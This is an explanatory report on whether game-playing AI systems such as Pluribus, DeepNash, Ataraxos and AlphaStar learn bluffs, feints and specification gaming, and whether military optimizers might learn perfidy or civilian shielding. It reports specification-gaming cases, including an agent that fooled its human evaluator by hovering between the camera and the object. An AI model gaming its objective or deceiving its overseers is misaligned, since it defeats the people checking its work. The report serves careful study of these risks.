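# Learned deception and rule exploitation in game-playing AI as evidence about military optimizers

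## What counts as deception, rule exploitation and a forbidden ruse

Game-playing AI systems are programs that learn to win games, mostly by practice, and several have learned to mislead their opponents. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) lists a poker program that bluffed people into folding, a StarCraft II program that sent troops to one place to distract from another, and CICERO, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy that broke promises to its allies. Other programs have earned high scores by exploiting flaws in the simulated worlds where they practised.

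A military system could learn by methods similar to those used to train game-playing agents. In this report, a battlefield optimizer is any military system that searches for or learns the actions that best achieve a stated mission objective. If agents trained to win games learn to deceive and exploit rules, would a battlefield optimizer trained to win learn to use means that the law of war forbids, such as feigning surrender or sheltering behind civilians?

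Much of the disagreement over that question comes from ambiguous terms. "Deception" covers both a camouflage net, which is lawful, and a false surrender, which can be a war crime. "Cheating" can mean breaking a rule or finding a move that the rule-writer never thought of.

### How game-playing agents learn

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and sooner or later receives a number called the reward. Designers decide what earns reward, such as one point for a win and nothing for a loss. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to higher reward more likely. If a win by skill and a win by trickery both earn one point, training reinforces them equally.

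A toy game shows how this can produce a trick. A raider has to enter a camp by its north or south gate, and a guard can cover only one. The raider starts toward one gate in full view. The guard then commits to a gate, and the raider carries on or switches without seeing the guard's choice. The raider earns 1 for entering an uncovered gate and 0 otherwise; the guard's rewards are the reverse.

Suppose the raider's untrained policy happens to carry on more often than it switches. The guard then earns more by going wherever the raider first headed, and training strengthens that habit. Once the guard does this reliably, the raider earns nothing by carrying on and 1 every time it switches, so training strengthens switching. The raider has learned a feint, a movement meant to draw the opponent away from the real attack. Nobody programmed the feint, and training rewarded the raider for getting in,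 not for misleading the guard.

The guard keeps learning too, and will eventually stop relying on the raider's first move. Against a guard that keeps adapting, the raider can do no better than to switch at random half the time, which gets it through the gate in half its attempts. Training in which an agent improves in this way against copies or earlier versions of itself is called self-play. Self-play gives the agent an opponent of roughly equal strength at every stage, but exposes it only to tactics that have emerged in its own training.

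Learning this way takes many attempts, so the agent usually practices in a simulator, a program that computes what follows from each action. A few lines of code could simulate the two gates. An aircraft simulator has to approximate the physics of flight, and the approximation will be wrong somewhere. The simulator also determines what the agent can try. The raider at the gates will never learn to wave a white flag, because its simulator contains no flag and no guard who would hold fire on seeing one.

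### Deception with and without intention

In the everyday sense, a person who deceives wants a listener to believe something that the person knows is false. Park and colleagues set this account aside for AI systems because it is hard to tell whether such systems have beliefs and desires at all. They define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The false beliefs must follow from a regular pattern of behaviour, which excludes accidents, and the system's optimization for something else, such as winning, must explain that pattern. Park and colleagues argue that, for judging risk, it is enough to ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human being.

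The raider's policy might be just a short table of probabilities. If deception requires intention, such a table either does not deceive or cannot be clearly classified. The policy does count as deceptive under the behavioural definition, since the guard regularly goes to the wrong gate while it still trusts the first move, and the raider's habit exists because those errors benefit the raider.

The definition used by Park and colleagues is broad enough to also include language models that repeat popular misconceptions because their training rewarded imitation of human text. That is a real problem, but it is very different from a feint. A narrower definition works better for contests between opponents: behaviour is deceptive if it regularly produces false beliefs *because* doing so serves the agent's objective. This definition suggests testing whether the behaviour still earns its reward when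 the opponent has full information. A feint fails if the guard can see which gate the raider will finally choose, whereas a raider that gets in by outrunning the guard still succeeds.

In self-play the victim of a deception is also a program, and it is fair to doubt that a program believes anything. The legal scholar Dora Velenczei raises the same doubt about weapons in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*. She writes that lawyers generally take the words "belief", "confidence" and "trust" in the law on treacherous deception to require a conscious mind, and she concludes that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense is very limited, if it exists at all. In one of her examples, a weapon is programmed to hold fire at a white flag, and an enemy abuses the flag to attack personnel. For the study of games, it is enough that the opponent acts as it would if the false thing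 were true, but this weaker sense of belief cannot simply be applied in law.

### Gaming the objective

Specification gaming differs from deception. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 survey from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues apply the term to behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. In another, an agent steering a boat in a racing game received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, which was meant to encourage it towards the finish. It circled, hitting the same blocks, and never completed the race.

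Nobody held a false belief in either case. The designers could see the boat circling, for example. The raider's feint is deception without specification gaming, because the designers asked for a raider that gets through the gate and the feint does what they asked. Deception and specification gaming can also coincide. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to grasp an object while a human evaluator judged its attempts. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which earned reward in an unintended way by making the evaluator believe it had grasped the object.

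Whether a behavior counts as specification gaming depends on what the designers intended, so examining the agent alone cannot settle the question. The inventiveness behind specification gaming also produced Move 37, which surprised Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it.

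If a commander wants to win lawfully but the engineers specify only "win" as the objective, a learned false surrender would be both deception and specification gaming. Parking a missile launcher beside a school so that the enemy will not fire would be specification gaming without deception, because the enemy can see the school. If the commander had wanted the forbidden tactic all along, using it would not be specification gaming, because the system would be doing what the commander intended.

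Specification gaming that depends on a flaw in the simulated world is called a simulator exploit. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that similar failures can happen outside simulators, because the underlying cause is a false assumption by the designers, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. Their example is a traffic-control system whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. The same argument would apply to real battlefields, even though their physics has no software bugs.

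The reply is sound, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Simulator exploits are poor evidence that any particular trick would work outside the simulator, but they are good evidence that optimization finds its designers' false assumptions. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses, so a specification that was harmless with one agent may not be harmless with a more capable one.

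### Where the law draws the line

The law of war permits a great deal of deception. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. In the edition by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), article 37 states that ruses of war "are not prohibited" and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A ruse may mislead an enemy or tempt him to act recklessly, but it must not break any other rule of the law of war or exploit his trust in the protection that this law gives. In a real war, the raider's feint would be a lawful mock operation.

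Perfidy is the deception that article 37 forbids. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, break its definition into three cumulative elements, to which the article's opening sentence adds a fourth, the harm:

1. There is an identifiable act.
2. The act invites an enemy to believe that the law of war protects him, or that it obliges him to protect someone else.
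3. The invitation comes with intent to betray that confidence.
4. An enemy dies, suffers injury or falls into captivity as a result.

The treaty's examples are pretending to surrender or to want to negotiate under a flag of truce, pretending to be wounded or sick, posing as a civilian, and feigning protected status by using the emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict.

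The second element separates perfidy from a ruse by what the enemy is led to believe. An inflatable tank misleads the enemy about where the tanks are, while a soldier who pretends to be wounded misleads the enemy about whether they may legally shoot. Henderson and colleagues test this boundary with drones disguised as animals. They see no legal bar to a combat drone that looks like a wild bird, because wild birds have no special protection in war. They treat an unmarked underwater drone that imitates a fish in much the same way. If the enemy leaves it alone because it seems harmless, the case is closer to camouflage than to perfidy, since its operators have not deliberately invited trust in a legal status.

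Learned behaviour does not fit well with the requirement that perfidy be deliberate. Velenczei calls the intent to betray the subjective element of perfidy, and Henderson and colleagues note that it is legally unclear whether a court should judge this element by what the attacker had in mind or by outward signs. A policy that learned to imitate a surrendering soldier because doing so raised its reward meets the behavioural definition of deception. Meeting that definition does not establish whether anyone intended to betray, or who would be liable if no human intended the tactic.

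The fourth element narrows the ban more than most people expect. Henderson and colleagues point out that article 37 does not cover a treacherous trick that destroys only a building or a car. Corn, a former US Army lawyer, adds in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) that a trick that fails for any reason is not the crime of perfidy. Corn finds this illogical and wants the law to recognize attempted perfidy. Corn also notes that, with so few prosecutions, it is uncertain how direct the link between trick and harm must be. Sean Watts argues in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) that states have narrowed the ban until it no longer adequately protects good faith between enemies. On the current reading, a weapon could feign surrender many times, harm nobody, and not violate article 37.

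It might still violate article 38, which forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and other emblems, signs or signals that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol provide for, and unauthorized use of the United Nations emblem. It also forbids deliberate misuse of other recognized protective signs, including the flag of truce. Henderson and colleagues stress that these bans apply even when nobody is killed, injured or captured. For example, painting a red cross on an ammunition truck is unlawful as soon as the truck is in use.

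Shielding a military target with civilians requires no deceit. It works because the enemy sees the civilians and obeys the law, so it belongs with rule exploitation more than with bluffs and feints. Article 51(7) forbids a party to use the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from military operations, or to direct civilians' movements for that purpose. Article 28 has a parallel rule against using medical aircraft to protect military targets. The wording covers attempts, so a shield that fails to deter the enemy is still a violation. A unit that merely happens to be near civilians does not breach article 51(7), because it lacks the required purpose. Under article 51(8), a violation does not free the other side from its own duties toward the civilians.

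These rules do not bind every state in the same form. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), a chapter of the US field manual, acknowledges that the United States is outside the Protocol and warns that partner states may read the same provision differently. States outside the Protocol remain bound by the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously". That wording omits capture, so Corn counts capture by perfidy as an offence only for states that have joined the Protocol.

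The American position is the stricter one on fighters who cannot distinguish themselves from civilians. Article 44(3) lets them keep their combatant status if they carry their arms openly during an engagement and while visibly deploying for an attack, and it exempts such conduct from the ban on feigning civilian status. President Reagan objected in 1987 that this would endanger civilians by helping irregular fighters hide among them. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a yearbook chapter covering 2011, found no single authoritative reference for which of the Protocol's provisions the United States accepts.

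The Red Cross regards the ban on perfidy as customary law in civil wars too, but Henderson and colleagues consider this not entirely settled. The statute of the International Criminal Court does cover treacherous killing and wounding in both international and civil wars.

### Five questions for each case

A bluffing poker program and a false surrender are both deceptive in the behavioural sense, but that alone is little reason to treat the first as evidence for the second. Five questions help to judge how much a given case from a game applies to military optimizers.

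1. *Did deception earn reward?* Usually the reward is for winning, and deception pays only indirectly, as at the two gates. If the designers rewarded deception directly, its appearance is no surprise and says little about what other objectives would produce.
2. *Did the rules allow it?* Bluffing is part of poker. An agent that bluffs has learned the game, and its nearest military counterpart is a lawful ruse.
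3. *Did the agent learn it from reward, copy it from humans, or receive it from programmers?* Only learning from reward shows that optimization can find a deceptive tactic unprompted. An agent with human games in its training data may be repeating what people did.
4. *Did anyone measure it, or only describe it?* A striking anecdote from one match can establish that a behaviour occurred. It cannot establish that the behaviour was regular, as the definition of deception requires, or that it contributed to winning.
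5. *Did any rule exist that the agent could break?* Many games make forbidden moves impossible. Chess software rejects an illegal move, so a chess program that never makes one has shown no restraint, and a program that wins by an unforeseen but legal move has broken nothing. Perfidy and shielding are physically possible acts that a rule forbids, and they pay because the other side keeps to the rules. A game bears directly on them only if its world contains such a rule, a way to violate it, and an opponent who respects it.

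## Bluffing in poker and Stratego

Bluffing means acting as if a hidden position were stronger or weaker than it is. A poker player bluffs, for example, by betting on a weak hand in the hope that the other player will fold. How often to bluff can be calculated, and programs that never saw a person play have learned to bluff.

### Why never bluffing loses money

Suppose two poker players are competing for a pot of 100 chips, and one of them, the bettor, can make a final bet. The bettor's hand is equally likely to beat the caller's or lose to it, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can either check or bet 100 chips. If the bettor checks, both players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the 100, and then the better hand takes everything.

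The bettor should always bet a winning hand, since a bet can only add to the 100 chips the hand would win anyway. The best play with a losing hand is less obvious. The table gives the bettor's average winnings per deal under three policies.

| Policy with losing hands | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 50 | 100 |
| Bluff half the time | 75 | 75 |
| Always bluff | 100 | 50 |

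A bettor who never bluffs does very well against a caller who always calls, but a caller who notices that every bet means a winning hand will fold every time. The bettor then collects 100 chips on winning hands and nothing on the rest, an average of 50 a deal. Always bluffing fails too, because the caller can call every time. Bluffing with half of the losing hands earns an average of 75 whatever the caller does, and no other policy guarantees as much.

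The general rule comes from the caller's side of the bet. Let P be the pot, B the bet, and x the share of bluffs among all the bettor's bets. Calling a bluff wins P + B, and calling a winning hand loses B, so the average gain from calling is x(P + B) − (1 − x)B. That gain is zero when

x = B / (P + 2B).

At this share, calling more or less often makes no difference to the caller's winnings. When the bet equals the pot, x is one third. In the example, out of every four deals the bettor bets two winning hands, bluffs with one losing hand and checks the other, so one bet in three is a bluff. The share is one bluff in every four bets when the bet is half the pot, and two in every five when the bet is twice the pot.

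A matching calculation applies to the caller, who makes a bluff break even by folding B / (P + B) of the time, or half the time in the example. Each bluff then wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half, so bluffs earn nothing on average. Bluffing helps the bettor by giving the caller a reason to call, which raises the average gain on winning hands to 150 chips. A bettor who gave up bluffing would lose nothing as long as the caller kept calling half the time, but would earn less once the caller noticed and stopped calling.

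This calculation doesn't require a disposition to lie. It uses only the size of the pot and the size of the bet. A learning program can reach roughly the right bluffing rate through reward alone, because bluffs earn chips when opponents fold too often, and training then makes bluffs more likely. The raider at the two gates, who ends up switching at random half the time, faces a simpler version of the same problem.

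A bluff still counts as deception under the behavioural definition, because it stops working once the cards are face up. But it changes a good opponent's beliefs only modestly. The caller in the example knows that one bet in three is a bluff but cannot tell which bets are bluffs. Bluffing at the optimal rate therefore works mostly by concealment, because it keeps a bet from revealing the hand behind it.

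Two programs that learn against each other do not automatically settle at these rates. If the caller folds too much, the bettor learns to bluff more. The caller then learns to call, the bettor stops bluffing, and the caller goes back to folding. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the learning dynamics of games with hidden information as "cyclical, divergent, or chaotic" unless something damps them. Much of the engineering in the Stratego programs described below provides this damping.

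### From one bet to a full table

The poker program in the list by Park and colleagues is Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019 in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*. It plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Pluribus learned by self-play, without data from human games. The training algorithm estimated how each action would have done compared with the alternatives, then made the better actions more likely. During play, Pluribus refined the learned strategy by searching ahead from the current hand. In the main test it played 10,000 hands over 12 days, each time against five professionals, and won about five big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand).

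Before acting, Pluribus calculated what it would do with every hand it could have in that situation, not only the one it held, and balanced its bets across all of them. This is the one-bet calculation on a much larger scale. Bluffs are the bets that this plan assigns to weak hands. Pluribus was rewarded in chips, had no human examples to copy, and played a game whose rules allow bluffing, so it is good evidence that optimization alone can produce bluffs. Its win rate measures the whole strategy, so it does not show how much the bluffs contributed.

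A program can plan for every possible hand in Texas hold'em because a player holds only two hidden cards, which allow 1,326 combinations. Sokota and colleagues point out that the hidden pieces in Stratego can stand in more than 10³³ arrangements, far too many to go through one by one.

### Hidden pieces on a board

Stratego is a board wargame on a ten-by-ten grid. Each player sets up 40 pieces in secret and can see where the enemy's pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and at least one piece leaves the board. The higher-ranked piece usually wins. The strongest piece is the 10, or Marshal, but the low-ranked Spy captures it if the Spy attacks. Scouts rank only 2 but can cross many squares in one move. Capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game.

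A Stratego player who always made the same move in the same position would soon reveal the identities of their pieces. If only strong pieces chased, for example, the opponent could infer that any chasing piece was strong. Good play therefore requires randomness, as in poker, and sometimes using weak pieces as if they were strong.

DeepNash, a program from DeepMind, learned to do this from scratch. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by self-play and gave it no search, so it chose each move directly from its learned policy. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes how the training avoided cycling through the same strategies. The algorithm first altered the game to penalize straying far from a reference policy. It then learned a solution to the altered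 game, made that solution the new reference, and repeated the process.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the resulting bluffs with three positions:

- DeepNash used a hidden Scout to chase an enemy 8, as a player would normally do only with a 9 or a 10. The opponent took the Scout for the 10, attacked it with the Spy, and lost the Spy.
- DeepNash moved its own hidden 10 in a way that made the opponent take it for a weaker piece. Almost any piece that attacks a concealed 10 is lost.
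- A hidden Scout approached the opponent's 10 as if it were a Spy. The 10 cannot safely let an unknown piece come close when that piece may be the only one that can capture it by attacking.

The best example of the value of secrecy involves no bluffing. DeepNash could have captured an enemy 6 with a hidden 9, but it left the 6 alone. The capture would have won a piece but revealed the 9. According to Physics Today, a Stratego player with fewer pieces can still be ahead by knowing more than the opponent, and DeepNash had learned to trade material for information.

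Perolat and colleagues selected these positions to illustrate the play, so they are not a measure of how often DeepNash bluffed or how often its bluffs worked. The strength of its opponents is also disputed. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the online platform Gravon, and Google DeepMind (2022) announced that it had reached an all-time top-three ranking there. Sokota and colleagues, who built a competing program, object that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that the opponents did not know they were facing a machine. They add that DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, where it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues have an interest in criticizing a rival program, but their objection matters here because champions may see through bluffs that fool average players.

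### How Ataraxos chooses a move

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, has since beaten Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion from the Netherlands, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the match to July 2025 and its publication in *Nature* to the issue of 1 October 2026.

The program has three parts: a policy, a belief network and a search.

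The policy consists of two neural networks. A setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, and a move network chooses which piece to move and where, and estimates who will win. Both learned by self-play, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training made moves more likely when they led to better results than the network had predicted. To keep learning stable, the researchers also penalized the move network for departing from random play and gave the setup network a bonus for variety. They reduced the penalty and the bonus as training went on. When they did so too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

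These extra terms complicate the question of what Ataraxos was rewarded for. The designers didn't reward it for misleading an opponent, but they did push it to be unpredictable, at least early on, and an unpredictable player is already harder to read. The network also receives a rough estimate of what the opponent could know about each of Ataraxos's pieces, calculated as if both sides had set up and moved at random. This estimate is useful for concealment, although the program had to learn how to use it.

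The belief network estimates the identities of the enemy's hidden pieces from what one player can see. The researchers trained it on games that the finished policy played against itself, using the pieces' true identities as the correct answers. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones, so it can produce whole arrangements that are plausible given how the enemy has played.

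Each move of a game against a human then comes from a short search:

1. The belief network generates a set of plausible arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
2. For each legal move, the program tries that move under each arrangement and lets the move network play both sides for the next 39 moves. This makes about 1,000 imagined continuations in total.
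3. It averages the estimated outcomes for each legal move.
4. It shifts the policy's probabilities towards the moves with the better averages, and draws its actual move at random from the result.

The last step can shift the probabilities a lot. With the settings Sokota and colleagues report, and all else equal, a move that looks better by 0.01 on the scale from −1 to 1 becomes about 1.6 times as likely as the alternative. An advantage of 0.1 makes it more than 90 times as likely. The update also includes a penalty for moving away from the policy's original probabilities. When the researchers removed that penalty, the program played much worse than the policy did without search, because the search had begun to exploit quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share.

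The system chooses a bluff as it chooses any other move, because it tends to lead to good positions, and no component represents a lie. In the simulated continuations, the move network plays the enemy's side using only what the enemy could see. If an advancing Scout makes the simulated enemy retreat, the positions that follow get better estimates, and the advance becomes more likely. The same steps would favour an honest threat from a real 10.

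The self-play training took one week and 163 million games on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used for AI. Training the belief network took another four days on four of the same processors. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost at under 8,000 dollars at 2025 prices. They estimate that DeepNash, which played about 5.5 billion games in training, would cost between 3 and 4.5 million dollars.

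### The evidence on Ataraxos's bluffs

The match against Niemeijer was a hard test of concealment. It ran over three weeks, which gave him time to study earlier games and prepare. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so any weakness he found would remain in the next game, and they paid him extra for every win and draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who co-wrote the DeepNash paper, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program.

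In the one-bet example, an opponent can profit by working out that a bettor bluffs too often or too rarely. Niemeijer had 20 games against Ataraxos and a financial incentive to look for such patterns, and he won once. This is indirect evidence that Ataraxos bluffs at close to the right rate, but Niemeijer may have missed a weakness or lost for reasons unrelated to bluffing.

Results were similar in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. Sokota and colleagues say it calls for more risk-taking and bluffing than the full version. A version of Ataraxos trained for Barrage won every 50-game series it played against three of the four top-ranked players, including two against Niemeijer. He lost the first by only 26 games to 21, with 3 draws, when the program played without search. With search, the program beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had by then learned a good deal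 about its setups.

The paper and its technical supplement do not count bluffs or measure how much they contributed to winning, but they do summarize what players noticed. Players found Ataraxos's pieces harder to read than those of human opponents. They reported that it uses some bluffs less than people do, and uses others that people consider too risky to try. Experienced players are well placed to recognize a bluff once the piece is revealed, but their impressions cannot show how regularly Ataraxos bluffs.

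One of the paper's experiments comes closer to measuring how much it helps to see through the enemy's concealment. The researchers replaced the learned belief network with the beliefs that would be correct if the enemy played at random. The program's rating on the Elo scale, also used in chess, fell from 2218 to 2148, although the margins of error overlap slightly. An opponent's moves seem to reveal useful information, which is also why it helps to disguise one's own.

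It should be possible to count Ataraxos's bluffs properly. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* is a public archive of all 20 games, and the researchers have released their code. Someone could train a belief network to predict Ataraxos's pieces from what its opponent could see, then record how often Ataraxos's moves made the predictions worse and what happened next.

Gabriele Farina of MIT, one of the developers, suggests another reason why the program is hard to read. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports him saying that a person may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas Ataraxos does not overcorrect and so does not give away its secrets. Unlike human bluffers, who have to control their nerves as well as their strategy, a program plays a bluff like any other move.

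### Legal moves only

Programs now learn concealment in several different games. In addition to the results in poker and both forms of Stratego, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where much of the enemy's position is hidden and players have to reason about what the opponent knows. A battlefield optimizer trained against an adapting enemy in a world with hidden information would very likely learn to hide its intentions and sometimes to misrepresent its strength. Advancing a weak unit as if it were strong would be a lawful ruse. Feints with whole armies are ruses of the same kind, and other games test them more directly.

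The evidence about forbidden deception is much weaker, because Stratego forbids no deception. The simulator uses an action mask to remove every illegal move before Ataraxos chooses, so the program's compliance with the rules of competitive Stratego, such as those against endlessly repeating a move or chasing a piece in circles, is not evidence of restraint. The game also has no surrender or protected pieces. Whether such a game can treat signals of protected status as moves is a separate problem.

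Stratego has some unwritten norms. Players told the researchers that when Ataraxos is losing, it stalls and pesters its opponent more aggressively than people do, in ways that some players consider rude. The rules permit this. The etiquette existed only among human players, and Ataraxos learned without them, so nothing in its training could have discouraged the behaviour. Likewise, a restriction left out of a military simulator would not influence a policy trained in it, even if the soldiers using the system took that restriction for granted.

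The low cost of training Ataraxos also depends on its simulator. Sokota and colleagues conclude that their approach brings practical AI within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Stratego meets that condition unusually well because its rules are short and complete, and the researchers designed their simulator to compute roughly 10 million board updates a second. The researchers list military conflict among the real settings with hidden information, and the US Office of Naval Research funded part of the work. But no comparably fast and accurate simulator of a war exists, and building one good enough to train in would probably cost a military user far more than the training itself.

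## Feints in StarCraft II and Generals.io

Stratego players can see where every enemy piece stands and have to guess only what it is, but a player of StarCraft II, a science-fiction video game from Blizzard Entertainment, may not even know that an enemy army exists. Each side gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's base. Both players act continually rather than in turns. A "fog of war" hides every area a player is not scouting, and Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft victory was as worrying as it was impressive* notes that players therefore work constantly to see what the opponent is doing.

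A feint takes advantage of this partial view. It works only if the opponent sees the diversion and either misses the real attack or notices it too late. Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, learned to feint. Their evidence is thin, and even with better evidence, AlphaStar's training would make it hard to tell a feint it discovered from one it copied.

### How AlphaStar learned

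AlphaStar has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of them before it learns whether it has won. A program that started from random play would have almost no chance of finding a good strategy, so DeepMind started from human games. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post from October of that year, describes how the strongest version learned:

1. A neural network learned to imitate recorded human games. Imitation alone produced a policy that played better than 84% of active players.
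2. Copies of this policy then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against one another in what DeepMind calls a league.
3. Throughout the league stage, a further training technique kept pulling the agents' exploration back towards human strategies.

DeepMind used the league to counter the cycling that can also occur in self-play in poker and Stratego. Practising against a mixture of all earlier strategies helps, but DeepMind found that it was not enough for StarCraft II. The league therefore combined main agents, which tried to beat everyone, with exploiter agents, which tried to expose the main agents' flaws even if that left the exploiters weak against other opponents.

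Exploiters could plausibly learn to feint. Suppose a main agent sends its whole army towards any enemy it glimpses. An exploiter can then win by showing it a few units in the wrong place, and training will reinforce this tactic until the main agent learns to keep troops at home. This is the same contest as the one at the two gates, but with many more moves. DeepMind does not report an exploiter learning to feint this way.

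DeepMind's account of the league's tactics covers an earlier version, described in *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that announced the program. That league ran for 14 days, and each agent had its own objective, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit. Risky early rushes did well at first and then disappeared. Later agents built more workers, or sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the enemy's economy. Such a raid is not a feint, because its purpose is the damage it does.

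### The dispute over speed and sight

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, winning all five games against each. These agents saw the whole map at once, except for areas hidden by the fog of war, while a human player has to move a camera around it. In January 2019 MaNa won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to use the camera and had trained for only seven days.

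DeepMind attributed the ten wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, noting that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds ran at 495 actions a minute and MaNa's at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between two selections without giving any orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle and every command was precise.

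Korzekwa then examined 15 games between human professionals. Their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute. After excluding repeated clicks and orders to the base, he could not confidently find any above about 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times. Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided AlphaStar's matches, though he thought the question was harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics did.

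The October 2019 version of AlphaStar used the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That is 264 a minute, but the game's own meter can count one of these actions as up to three, so its figures are not directly comparable. A professional player approved the limits. Playing anonymously on Blizzard's public server, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked players, according to the *Nature* paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

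Garisto (2019) quotes the AI researcher Dave Churchill, who thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and not yet close to the level of a world champion.

If speed won the early matches, the victories provide little evidence about deception. Also, a player who can control troops in several places at once can carry out two real attacks together, which a spectator may mistake for an attack and a diversion. Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar found this easier because it could see the whole map, and that it used the advantage to great effect in its five wins over MaNa.

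### Tracing the claim that AlphaStar feints

Park and colleagues describe AlphaStar's feints in two ways. In their summary and in a list of examples, they say it pretends to move troops in one direction while secretly planning a different attack. In their section on StarCraft II, they say it sends forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. They write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" this, but they do not identify a game or say how many times AlphaStar feinted. The only source they cite for the claim is a 2019 Vox article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*.

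The article dates from 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar. Only 11 games were public at that point, ten from December and the exhibition game that MaNa won, and AlphaStar used a different agent in each. Someone watching them could have noticed a feint, but no single agent played often enough to show that feinting was a regular pattern, as Park and colleagues' definition requires.

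Park and colleagues also say that this ability helped AlphaStar "defeat 99.8% of active human players". AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of players, which does not mean it beat them. More importantly, the rating belongs to the October version. DeepMind started that version's league with new agents that had only imitated human games, rather than reusing agents from earlier experiments. An observation from January cannot show that feints helped a different set of agents earn their rating nine months later.

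DeepMind's two posts do not mention feints, and the professionals they quote talk mostly about novelty. TLO said that AlphaStar took well-known strategies and turned them on their head, and MaNa was struck by how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Neither player describes a diversion drawing him to the wrong place.

Unfamiliar play can produce the same confusion as a feint. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz said that where AlphaStar built far more of some units than a professional would expect, it was unclear whether it was "out-thinking or rather out-surprising" its opponent. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report from the StarCraft community, lists one of these choices, the excess of workers, among the decisions that professionals would consider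 questionable.

The match arrangements added to the surprise. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder* recounts that TLO tried to adjust to the first agent's favourite moves, but he was facing agents with different tendencies. Pim Niemeijer, by contrast, played 20 games of Stratego against an unchanging Ataraxos. A professional who guesses wrong about an unfamiliar agent has a false belief, but that does not make the agent's policy deceptive, because it might have done just as well against someone who guessed right.

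AlphaStar may well have feinted, since good human players do and it learned from their games. The published evidence is at best an observation that it feinted, with no count of how often. DeepMind released the replays of both the early matches and the online games, so researchers could count the feints.

### Discovered or copied

Counting AlphaStar's feints would still not show where they came from. Korzekwa notes that StarCraft players regularly use ploys to deceive each other, so the recorded games presumably contain many feints. A network trained to predict a human's next action can learn to send a small force to one side of the map at the right moment without ever being rewarded for misleading anyone.

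Reinforcement learning then changes the copied habits. If feints lose games, training should make them rarer, so a feint's survival in the league is some evidence that it is useful. This evidence is limited because AlphaStar's training also pulled it towards human strategies, which could preserve a human habit that neither helped nor hurt.

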